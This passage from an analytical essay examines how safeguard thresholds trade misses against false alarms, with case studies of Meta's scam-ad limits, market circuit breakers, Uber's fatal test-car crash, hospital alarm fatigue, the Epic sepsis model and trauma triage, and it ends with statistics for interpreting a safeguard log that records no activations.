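Horwitz's account does not identify who chose 95%, or why. Other limits in the same documents are evidence that revenue influenced Meta's enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" accumulated more than 500 strikes and stayed open. That difference is hard to explain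 except by money, since a big spender's fraudulent ads presumably reach more victims. In a later article, Horwitz reported that Meta had also decided against verifying every advertiser's identity. Meta expected verification to cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue.

Meta had plenty of evidence that its rules were missing scam ads. A document from December 2024 estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, and another put the annual revenue from such ads at about $7 billion. Much of the fraud came from advertisers Meta's own systems had already flagged.

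Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. Tests of penalty bids, he said, had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. He does not address the 95% figure in his quoted replies. Meta's *Wzmacniamy w Polsce ochronę przed oszustwami* (2026), a statement for Polish readers, calls the Reuters reporting unreliable. It adds that Meta wants 90% of its ad revenue to come from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 70% in 2025.

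The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in April 2026, accusing it of misleading users. The complaint contrasts Meta's public claim to fight scams "aggressively" with the limits that Reuters reported (Lennett, *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms*, 2026). In another dispute over scam ads, Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

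The best argument for a high threshold is that a mistaken ban can destroy a small business that depends on Facebook for its customers. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's software was deleting ordinary accounts in error, and that users who appealed often had to deal with more software. A surcharge is also a graded response of the sort that Swets and colleagues recommended. But another graded response would be to suspend new ads until the advertiser proves its identity. An honest business would then be delayed by some days, while a fraudulent one would lose its account. The surcharge instead lets Meta collect more from each suspicious ad that still runs.

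### The wrong quantity: the crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell to about 9% below its previous close and then recovered most of the loss within minutes. The US market-wide circuit breakers, which stop all share trading when prices fall too far, did not trip because their lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m., and the Dow reached its low at about 2:47.

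*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report on the crash by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, identified more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their value moments before. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000. Buyers had vanished from the market for individual shares within minutes, while the circuit breakers measured how far the Dow had fallen since the day before. A company outside the Dow could lose nearly all its value without moving the index. A safeguard that measured a more relevant quantity did work that afternoon. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading when orders would move the price of a futures contract too far at once. This mechanism stopped trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds,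 after which the price stabilised and began to recover.

The exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988, with the SEC's approval, to give traders time to think after the crash of October 1987. The first thresholds were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which the exchanges later raised to 350 and 550. As share prices rose, these fixed numbers of points became smaller percentages of the index. On 27 October 1997 the breakers closed the market early after a fall of only about 7%. Many people thought this unnecessary, and in 1998 the exchanges moved to falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. The best defence of the 10% threshold is that the only activation so far had looked like a false alarm, and closing the market traps people who need to sell. However, the breakers never tripped even in the autumn of 2008, during the worst financial crisis for decades, which was a warning that the new thresholds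 might be too high.

Since 2013 the thresholds have been falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500, a much broader index. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it is nearly the end of the day, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The S&P 500 was down about 8.6% at its lowest point on 6 May 2010, so the new rule would have stopped trading that afternoon. The rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as investors reacted to COVID-19. It is less clear whether the pauses helped, because on three of those days the index closed lower than it was when trading stopped. Separate limits on individual securities, which regulators began to introduce within weeks of the 2010 crash, were probably the more relevant reform for sudden collapses in single shares.

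### An added condition: the World Bank's pandemic insurance

The World Bank launched its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, when money arrived late. It was supposed to pay poor countries quickly once an outbreak met conditions set in advance. The World Bank said that such a scheme could have released $100 million as early as July 2014. In 2017 the Bank sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through derivatives. Investors received regular payments and would lose some or all of their money if the conditions were met.

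For Ebola, the insurance would pay out only if there were at least 250 confirmed deaths and at least 20 confirmed deaths in a second country. In August 2018 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak that killed almost 2,300 people before it ended in June 2020, the second-highest toll of any Ebola outbreak. Confirmed deaths passed 250 within about five months. The insurance could have provided up to $150 million, but it paid nothing because only a handful of people died across the border in Uganda.

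The World Bank designed the conditions with the reinsurers Swiss Re and Munich Re, using a model from the risk-modelling company AIR Worldwide. They could see from the history of Ebola that most outbreaks had stayed within one country, and that the major exception was the West African epidemic that had inspired the scheme. A rule based on that epidemic would be triggered by another like it, but not by a large outbreak within one country.

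The argument for the second-country rule is that insurance against rarer events costs less, and that an outbreak in one country is easier to pay for by other means. The facility had a separate cash fund with looser conditions for such outbreaks, which provided roughly $60 million for Ebola in Congo. That payment is a fair answer to the charge that the World Bank ignored the outbreak, but it does little to justify the insurance, whose main selling point was that written conditions would release money faster than officials could.

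COVID-19 did meet the conditions for coronaviruses, which included deaths in several countries, continuing growth in cases and a wait of 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak. The facility confirmed this in April 2020, weeks after the World Health Organization had described the outbreak as a pandemic, and paid out $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus. It divided the money among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The World Bank did not renew the insurance.

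### Fear of false activations: Uber's test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It had no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

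It then did nothing for one second. Uber's engineers had programmed this delay, which they called "action suppression", so that the software could check whether the hazard was real or the human operator could take over. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 18 metres in that time. Uber had also limited how hard and how abruptly the software could brake. After the delay, the software would brake up to those limits only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, the car would sound a warning and slow down gently. The warning came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

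Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because of false alarms. This was a reasonable worry because a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may be hit from behind, and software at this stage of development mistakes many things for obstacles. The best defence of the design is that a trained operator sat in the driver's seat to deal with emergencies. But the design made the operator's job harder, since the car gave no warning during the second of suppression. Researchers had known for decades that people are poor at supervising automation that usually works, but Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one in the autumn of 2017. The operator in Tempe had been looking at her phone. The Safety Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

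The requirement that braking must prevent the collision is harder to defend, because it left out the benefit of making a collision less severe. Hard braking for 1.2 seconds can take about 20 miles per hour off a car's speed. The car might still have hit Herzberg, but a pedestrian is much more likely to survive being hit at 20 miles per hour than at 39.

The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, so the results deserve some caution, but they suggest that the car already had a safeguard that was quicker to brake. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed its software to brake more abruptly, even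 when braking could only soften a collision. It also left Volvo's system on while the car drove itself.

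## What have alarms and triage in hospitals and control rooms taught about thresholds?

Uber delayed its test car's brakes to avoid false alarms, which low thresholds usually cause. Intensive care units have had frequent false alarms for decades. Their bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's pulse, breathing, blood pressure or heart rhythm goes past a limit, often for only a few seconds.

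### Alarms that need no action

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports that the monitors of 461 patients in five San Francisco intensive care units produced 2,558,760 alarms in March 2013. Most were silent on-screen messages, but 381,560 were audible. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms per day, or about one every eight minutes.

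Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six disturbances of heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient accounted for 5,725 of these alarms, so the average is a poor guide to a typical patient. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were too. The proportion of false alarms was 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes, and 97% for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm.

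A true alarm may also need no action. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm that doctors generally treat only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped every episode, only 12 of these alarms were for real episodes that lasted that long. They came from six patients, five of whom died. A nurse who ignored every alarm of this type would have missed all six patients, despite being right more than 99% of the time.

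The hospital's own settings caused some of the noise. The manufacturer had set the upper limit for heart rate at 150 beats per minute, and the hospital had lowered it to 130. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat had an average pulse of 130 to 135. Nobody adjusted the limit for this patient, whose monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. The hospital had also turned a silent message about another rhythm into an audible warning, which sounded 4,361 times, although under treatment guidelines the rhythm needs no treatment in hospital.

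In the cardiac unit, the alarm threshold was too strict about the size of a change in the heart tracing and too loose about its duration. Doctors suspect that the heart is short of blood when part of the tracing, the ST segment, shifts by 1 millimetre for at least a minute. The monitors were set to sound at 2 millimetres, even if the shift lasted less than a minute. As a result, 91% of the 6,196 ST alarms lasted a minute or less, while a steady shift of 1.5 millimetres would have set off no alarm.

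Better detection could remove some false alarms without changing thresholds. The patient with 5,725 alarms had weak electrical signals in six of the seven available tracings. The software therefore failed to count heartbeats and reported that the heart had slowed or stopped, even though the seventh tracing was strong enough to count from.

### Whether false alarms make people stop responding

Alarm fatigue occurs when people who have had many alarms that needed no action respond to new ones more slowly or less often. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died at an American hospital in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms. No staff on the unit remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

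In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The rest responded to nearly all of them or nearly none. Matching responses to the share of true alarms is a bad strategy when misses do serious harm. Someone who responds to a random quarter of the alarms misses three-quarters of the emergencies. If an alarm is true 25% of the time and a miss is more than three times as bad as a wasted response, people should respond every time.

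Evidence from real wards is similar but harder to interpret. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when they had received more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. But nurses who get many alarms may also be busier. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians accepted fewer electronic reminders as they received more of them, especially repeats about the same patient. The researchers found no sign that clinicians gradually lost interest in a newly introduced reminder. This suggests that people ignore alarms that tell them nothing new. That is a different problem from being worn out by noise and needs a different remedy.

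Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms. On one ward at Boston Medical Center, staff widened the heart-rate limits, silenced alarms that needed no action and made nurses respond in person to the rest. Audible alarms fell by 89%, and the hospital reported no harm from a missed event. However, the pilot was short and covered only one ward, so it probably included very few of the events that wider limits might miss.

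Whether false alarms cost lives is more disputed, and the best-known evidence comes from tornadoes. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms. This share is called the false-alarm ratio, and it equals one minus precision, so it is not the same as the false-alarm rate. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes in places with different false-alarm ratios. After allowing for other differences between tornadoes, they found that a ratio one standard deviation higher went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They also estimated that reducing false alarms helped about as much as warning people earlier, so forecasters could not expect to save lives just by moving the threshold up or down.

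American forecasters did raise their threshold for tornado warnings. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they now give fewer false alarms but miss more storms and leave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit despite these risks.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, cast doubt on the explanation. They surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. People believed that warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates were unrelated to the local record. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

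Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, while surveys record what people say they do. But if residents don't know how often their local warnings are false, it is hard to see how the false-alarm rate could change their behaviour. Places with many false alarms might also differ in ways the casualty study did not measure. Alarm fatigue is more plausible in hospitals, because a nurse who hears the same monitor all day has far more chance to learn that it is unreliable than a resident who gets a few tornado warnings a year. Even in hospitals, the evidence that alarm fatigue slows responses is considerably better than the evidence that it causes deaths.

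### How many alarms an operator can handle

Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, set numerical limits on alarms long before most hospitals tried to. In 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, followed hours of unstable operation. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms. Five years later, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, and the International Society of Automation followed with a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. ABB, which makes control systems, explains that EEMUA 191 starts from how much information an operator can process.

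The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines the targets from the two documents.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes, per operator | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for about a day | under 5 | more than 20 |

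The first target is based on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The average should be read alongside the other measures, because operators depend on alarms most when the plant is unstable. In an example from the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, alarms averaged 16.5 an hour, below the site's action limit of 18, but the rate was unacceptable for long periods.

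Many plants have missed these targets. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports on 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants. In normal running, about a third of them met EEMUA's target of less than one alarm per ten minutes, another quarter had between one and two, and the remaining 40% or so exceeded the limit of two. A nurse caring for two patients in Drew's study would have heard about 2.6 alarms every ten minutes from those patients' beds alone.

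A limit based on what staff can handle has the same weakness as the similar alert caps at U.S. Bank. All four measures in the table count alarms that sound, so a console with every alarm disconnected would meet every target. A process called "rationalisation" should prevent this. A team reviews the alarms one at a time and records why each exists, how urgent it is and what settings it needs. An alarm should indicate a problem that requires the operator to act.

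### Calls that nobody made: the MERIT trial

A good trigger condition helps only if people act when a patient meets it. Australian hospitals began to create medical emergency teams in the 1990s because patients on ordinary wards often showed signs of trouble hours before their hearts stopped. The team, usually led by intensive care staff, comes when a patient meets any one of several criteria, including a pulse below 40 or above 140, a systolic blood pressure below 90, or a nurse or doctor being seriously worried about the patient.

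The Medical Early Response Intervention and Therapy (MERIT) study tested this idea in 23 Australian hospitals. Researchers randomly assigned 12 hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to carry on as before. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* describes two months of baseline measurement, four months of staff training and six months with the teams in operation. The main outcome combined unexpected deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned admissions to intensive care, excluding deaths and arrests among patients with a do-not-resuscitate order.

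Ken Hillman and colleagues published the results in 2005. Hospitals with teams had 5.31 of these events per 1,000 admissions and the others had 5.86, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Staff in the hospitals with teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 calls to the ordinary cardiac arrest team in the others. But staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care.

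The criteria also missed many patients. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial, notes that fewer than half of the patients urgently admitted to intensive care had met them. If staff called the team for 30% of the patients who met the criteria, the team saw fewer than 15% of all these urgent admissions before they went to intensive care. Even very good teams could hardly have produced a large benefit in the trial when they were so rarely called in time.

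Looser criteria would have covered more patients, but staff were already not calling the team for most of those who qualified, so this does not show that the criteria were too strict. The EPOCH protocol reports that about 90% of the patients who met the criteria were referred to intensive care doctors in both groups of hospitals. Both that figure and the 30% can be right if ward staff usually telephoned an intensive care doctor instead of calling the team. In that case the patients were getting help anyway, and the criteria added little to the ward staff's judgment.

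The trial also cannot show how many unnecessary calls full compliance would have produced, because nobody knows how many patients met the criteria and came to no harm. The main outcome counted every unplanned admission to intensive care as a failure, although admission is sometimes the right result of a call.

*Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports better survival at a single hospital and argues that MERIT had too few hospitals, and too much variation between them, to detect a benefit. Staff at the single hospital had 12 months of preparation, compared with four in MERIT, and made 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients. This is more than five times the rate in MERIT, although patients recovering from major surgery presumably need more calls than the average patient.

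Many before-and-after studies have since found fewer cardiac arrests in hospitals that introduced teams. Some of that improvement might have happened without the teams. *Introduction of Medical Emergency Teams in Australia and New Zealand* followed some of the MERIT hospitals and found that the share of intensive care admissions due to cardiac arrest tended to fall in hospitals with and without teams. Even so, all 12 hospitals that had introduced a team for the trial still had one in 2007, and five of the other 11 had started one by 2005.

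### The Epic Sepsis Model

A score can also produce too many false alarms and too many misses at the same threshold. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals, released a program that regularly scores every patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score at which the program alerts staff.

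Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the program against 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. With the threshold at 6, the program raised alerts for 18% of patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Of those, only 183 had not received antibiotics in good time, so staff would have had to look into about 38 flagged patients to find one with sepsis whom they were not already treating promptly.

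Epic replied that the Michigan researchers had used a low threshold, which produces more false positives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic also said its system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives. The reply does not answer the main criticism, because the program missed 67% of cases and would have missed more with a higher threshold. The underlying problem was that the program ranked patients poorly, with an area under the ROC curve, $A$, of 0.63. The researchers' threshold of 6 was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended.

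Epic had reported an $A$ of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes and dated onset to when clinicians intervened. The program may therefore have learned to recognise patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, particularly as it used antibiotic orders as an input.

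Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this with 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital. When they counted every score up to discharge, $A$ was 0.87 and sensitivity was 79%. With only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis, $A$ fell to 0.62 and sensitivity to 38%. When they also excluded scores from after the first sign that doctors were testing for or treating sepsis, $A$ was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and sensitivity was 20%. Precision was then 5%, about the same as picking patients at random, because 4.9% of all hospitalisations involved sepsis.

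The last test is severe, because the first sign was often just a blood test for lactate. A doctor who orders one may be far from certain, so an alert could still help. But results were similar at two emergency departments in Houston. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and that only 14.7% of sepsis cases followed an alert within six hours.

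Epic released a second version in 2022, and hospitals can adjust it using their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The second version ranked patients better than the first at every site, with $A$ between 0.82 and 0.92. To compare the sites fairly, they found the score cutoff at each site that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

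| Health system | Base rate of sepsis | Score that catches 60% | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

A hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would therefore miss well over the 40% of cases that Emory misses. The four systems have different patients, and each had tuned the program to its own records. Michigan and Emory have similar base rates, so the base rate doesn't explain the differences. The table also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, when the program's scores are unreliable. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

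These precision figures count each hospital visit as one case. The program produces a new score every 15 minutes, and if each score is counted separately, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came within 12 hours before sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found the same difference at three hospitals near Boston that were running the second version without showing staff its scores. At a threshold of 25, there were six false alerts for each true one when they counted patients, and 24 when they counted predictions.

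Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts for some hours, but in the Boston data, muting alerts for eight hours lowered $A$ from 0.62 to 0.53, almost to chance. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alerts, which are common among patients who later develop sepsis, silenced later alerts that would have been correct. U.S. Bank's 90-day rule hid suspicious activity in the same way. The Boston result comes from a preprint about one hospital network that had not tuned the program, so other hospitals may get better results.

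Neither study of the second version measured deaths, but some other sepsis systems have been linked to lower mortality. Among patients flagged by a system called TREWS, those whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours were about 19% less likely to die than the rest, according to Roy Adams and colleagues (2022). Clinicians may have responded faster for reasons that also affected survival, although the researchers adjusted for many of these. Aaron Boussina and colleagues (2024) found that sepsis deaths fell by 17% in relative terms after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a program called COMPOSER.

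The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Saudi Arabia, published by Yaseen Arabi and colleagues in late 2024, with 60,055 patients on 45 wards. Wards switched on an electronic sepsis alert in random order, and deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alert. The alert used a crude rule that required two of three signs, which were fast breathing, low blood pressure and a change in mental state. It fired for about 15% of patients, not far below the 18% at Michigan. Frequent alerts are therefore not enough reason to reject a safeguard, and what staff do after an alert may matter as much as how well the software ranks patients.

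### Trauma triage states its trade-off

Unlike most of the organisations discussed so far, the American College of Surgeons has written down how many misses it will accept. It accepts up to 5% under-triage, which means treating a case as less urgent than it is. In return, it tolerates roughly 25% to 35% over-triage, which means treating a case as more urgent than it is. It tolerates more over-triage because a severely injured patient sent to the wrong hospital may die, while an unneeded trauma team loses some time.

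To interpret these percentages, a reader needs to know which patients are in the denominator. Many hospitals calculate under-triage as the share of patients treated without a full trauma team call who were severely injured, and over-triage as the share of patients with a call who were not. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 injured patients, 100 of them severely injured, and calls the full team for 60 of those 100 and for 30 others. Over-triage is 30 out of 90, or 33%, and under-triage is 40 out of 910, or 4.4%. The hospital meets both limits even though it did not call the team for 40% of its severely injured patients.

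For decisions made by ambulance crews, researchers usually measure under-triage as a share of the severely injured, so the 5% limit requires a sensitivity of at least 95%. Over-triage is then the false-alarm rate. Craig Newgard and colleagues found in 2011 that American crews missed 14% of severely injured patients and over-triaged 31% of the others. In a 2016 study, they found under-triage of 34% and over-triage of only 12%. By the surgeons' standard, the crews in the 2016 study were much too reluctant to declare an emergency and could have accepted many more false alarms.

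Emergency departments have similar rates. Dana Sax and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 departments in California, where nurses rank patients on a five-level scale called the Emergency Severity Index. They judged that nurses had under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%. Both figures look acceptable beside the trauma limits, but they are shares of all visits, and most visitors were never in danger. Of the patients who needed a life-saving intervention, nurses had put only 66% in the two most urgent levels. (Claims about under-triage by chatbots, such as ChatGPT Health, also depend on the denominator.)

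An outsider can measure how far a system falls short of a written limit, provided that the limit is set as a share of the dangerous cases. Writing the limit down does not ensure that anyone complies with it, as the ambulance figures show.

### Responses, owners and reviews

Some hospitals use graded responses. *In-hospital outcomes among older medical inpatients admitted to aged care wards* describes a two-tier system at a Sydney hospital, where moderately abnormal signs lead to a clinical review and worse ones bring the medical emergency team. Process plants grade their alarms by priority. Their standards suggest that about 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, so that high-priority alarms stay rare enough to get attention.

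Each alarm also needs somebody who must respond to it. Yasir Tarabichi led a randomised trial of Epic's first sepsis program in the emergency department at MetroHealth, in Cleveland. In the intervention group, the alert went to a pharmacist as well as to the treating clinicians. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the control group, even though the same program had ranked patients poorly at Michigan. The trial had only 598 patients and could not separate the pharmacist's contribution from that of the alert, but a pharmacist has the authority and a practical reason to ask why an antibiotic is late.

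The other sense is a person who maintains the threshold. EEMUA's *Alarm systems* (2015), the third edition of its guide, includes sections on an alarm co-ordinator and on assessing each alarm. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that alarm systems deteriorate where nobody has defined these roles, and notes that staff at existing plants often don't know why an alarm exists. Similarly, nurses using the San Francisco monitors could change the limits for their own patients, but nobody made sure that they did, even when a patient's monitor was sounding or flashing more than three times a minute.

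The Epic results, and earlier research on the program's first version in nine hospitals, are reasons to calibrate thresholds locally. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the program did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. Hospitals with the sickest patients therefore had the most reason to check it. The IChemE Safety Centre says that smaller plants and other industries should also adapt the alarm-rate targets.

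Thresholds set well at the start can become wrong as patients, equipment and staffing change. The criteria for both tiers of the Sydney system had not changed substantially for more than ten years, which could mean either that they worked or that nobody had checked them. The IChemE Safety Centre describes one way to test a proposed setting, which is to take the alarms from the past month or year and calculate how many would have sounded under it. This takes little effort and gives a good estimate of the workload. To learn which emergencies the new setting would have missed, the reviewer also needs a record of what happened to the people or equipment. Hospitals usually have one, because they record intensive care admissions and deaths whether or not an alarm sounded.

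## What can be concluded from a record with no activations?

If a safeguard has never activated, either nothing happened that should have triggered it, or it missed every event that should have. If there were several such events, it probably doesn't work. A hospital can often tell from its patient records whether there were any, but many other organisations have only an empty log and the date they switched the safeguard on.

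The length of time a safeguard has been in place is little help by itself, because time matters only if it brings demands, meaning situations in which the safeguard should act. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) count failures over time for a system that controls a dangerous process continuously. For a safety system that acts only when something else goes wrong, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, they use the probability of failure on demand, which is one minus the sensitivity. If a reactor runs for twenty years without needing its shutdown system, those years don't show whether the system works. A safeguard on a popular chatbot might face hundreds of demands in its first week.

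### The rule of three

Suppose a safeguard has faced $n$ demands and acted on all of them, so that its log is full. If it misses a share $p$ of demands, and the demands are independent, the chance of such a perfect record is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

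The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A company that wants to claim fewer than 1 miss in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 demands with no misses.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death or complication. After 60 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 5%. The approximation works when $n$ is above 30. For 3 demands it gives an upper bound of 100%, while the exact formula gives 63%, and with no demands there is no bound.

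The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives 59 harmless cases as the minimum needed to set a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that "95% confidence" means that if the true miss rate were above the bound, a perfect record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. This is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. The bound is also a poor estimate of the rate itself. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the rule for calculating it is pessimistic, and more so when people combine several bounds. Suppose each of ten parts has worked 300 times without failing. Adding ten bounds of 1% gives a 10% chance that some part fails on a given occasion, but if the risk were that high, at least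 one part would almost certainly have failed in testing. Treating the ten records together gives a bound of about 1% on the chance that any part fails.

The rule is too optimistic when demands resemble each other. Three thousand paraphrases of one suicidal message are nearly the same test repeated. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction that divides the number of cases by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of each group of similar cases and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 demands provide about as much information as 880 independent ones.

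### Known demands and no activations

The same rule can bound a safeguard's sensitivity when the number of crises is known. If a safeguard with sensitivity $s$ faces $n$ independent demands, the chance that it misses all of them is $(1-s)^n$. If a million conversations contain 1,500 crises, as in the earlier example, and the safeguard never fires, its sensitivity is below 3/1,500, or 0.2%, with 95% confidence. A safeguard that caught even 1% of crises would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing all 1,500.

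The conclusion holds even if the estimated number of crises is much too high. With 150 crises instead of 1,500, the bound is 2%. With only 15, it is about 18%, so the safeguard would still be missing more than four in five. The number of crises has to be estimated from something other than the activation log, because counting activations would give zero.

An empty log like this has two likely causes. The threshold may be far too high. With the score distributions assumed earlier, even a threshold of 5 would leave the log empty only about one time in ten. Or somebody may have disconnected the software or never connected it. An engineer can tell which by checking whether the software has been producing scores.

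An absence of false alarms also limits how high the false-alarm rate is likely to be, and calculating that limit requires no estimate of how common the danger is. If nearly a million harmless conversations produce no false alarm, the rate is below about 3 in a million. In the example, a rate that low requires a threshold of at least 4.5, at which the safeguard catches fewer than 1% of crises. A company could therefore advertise the safeguard as precise even though it misses almost every crisis.

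### When the number of demands is uncertain

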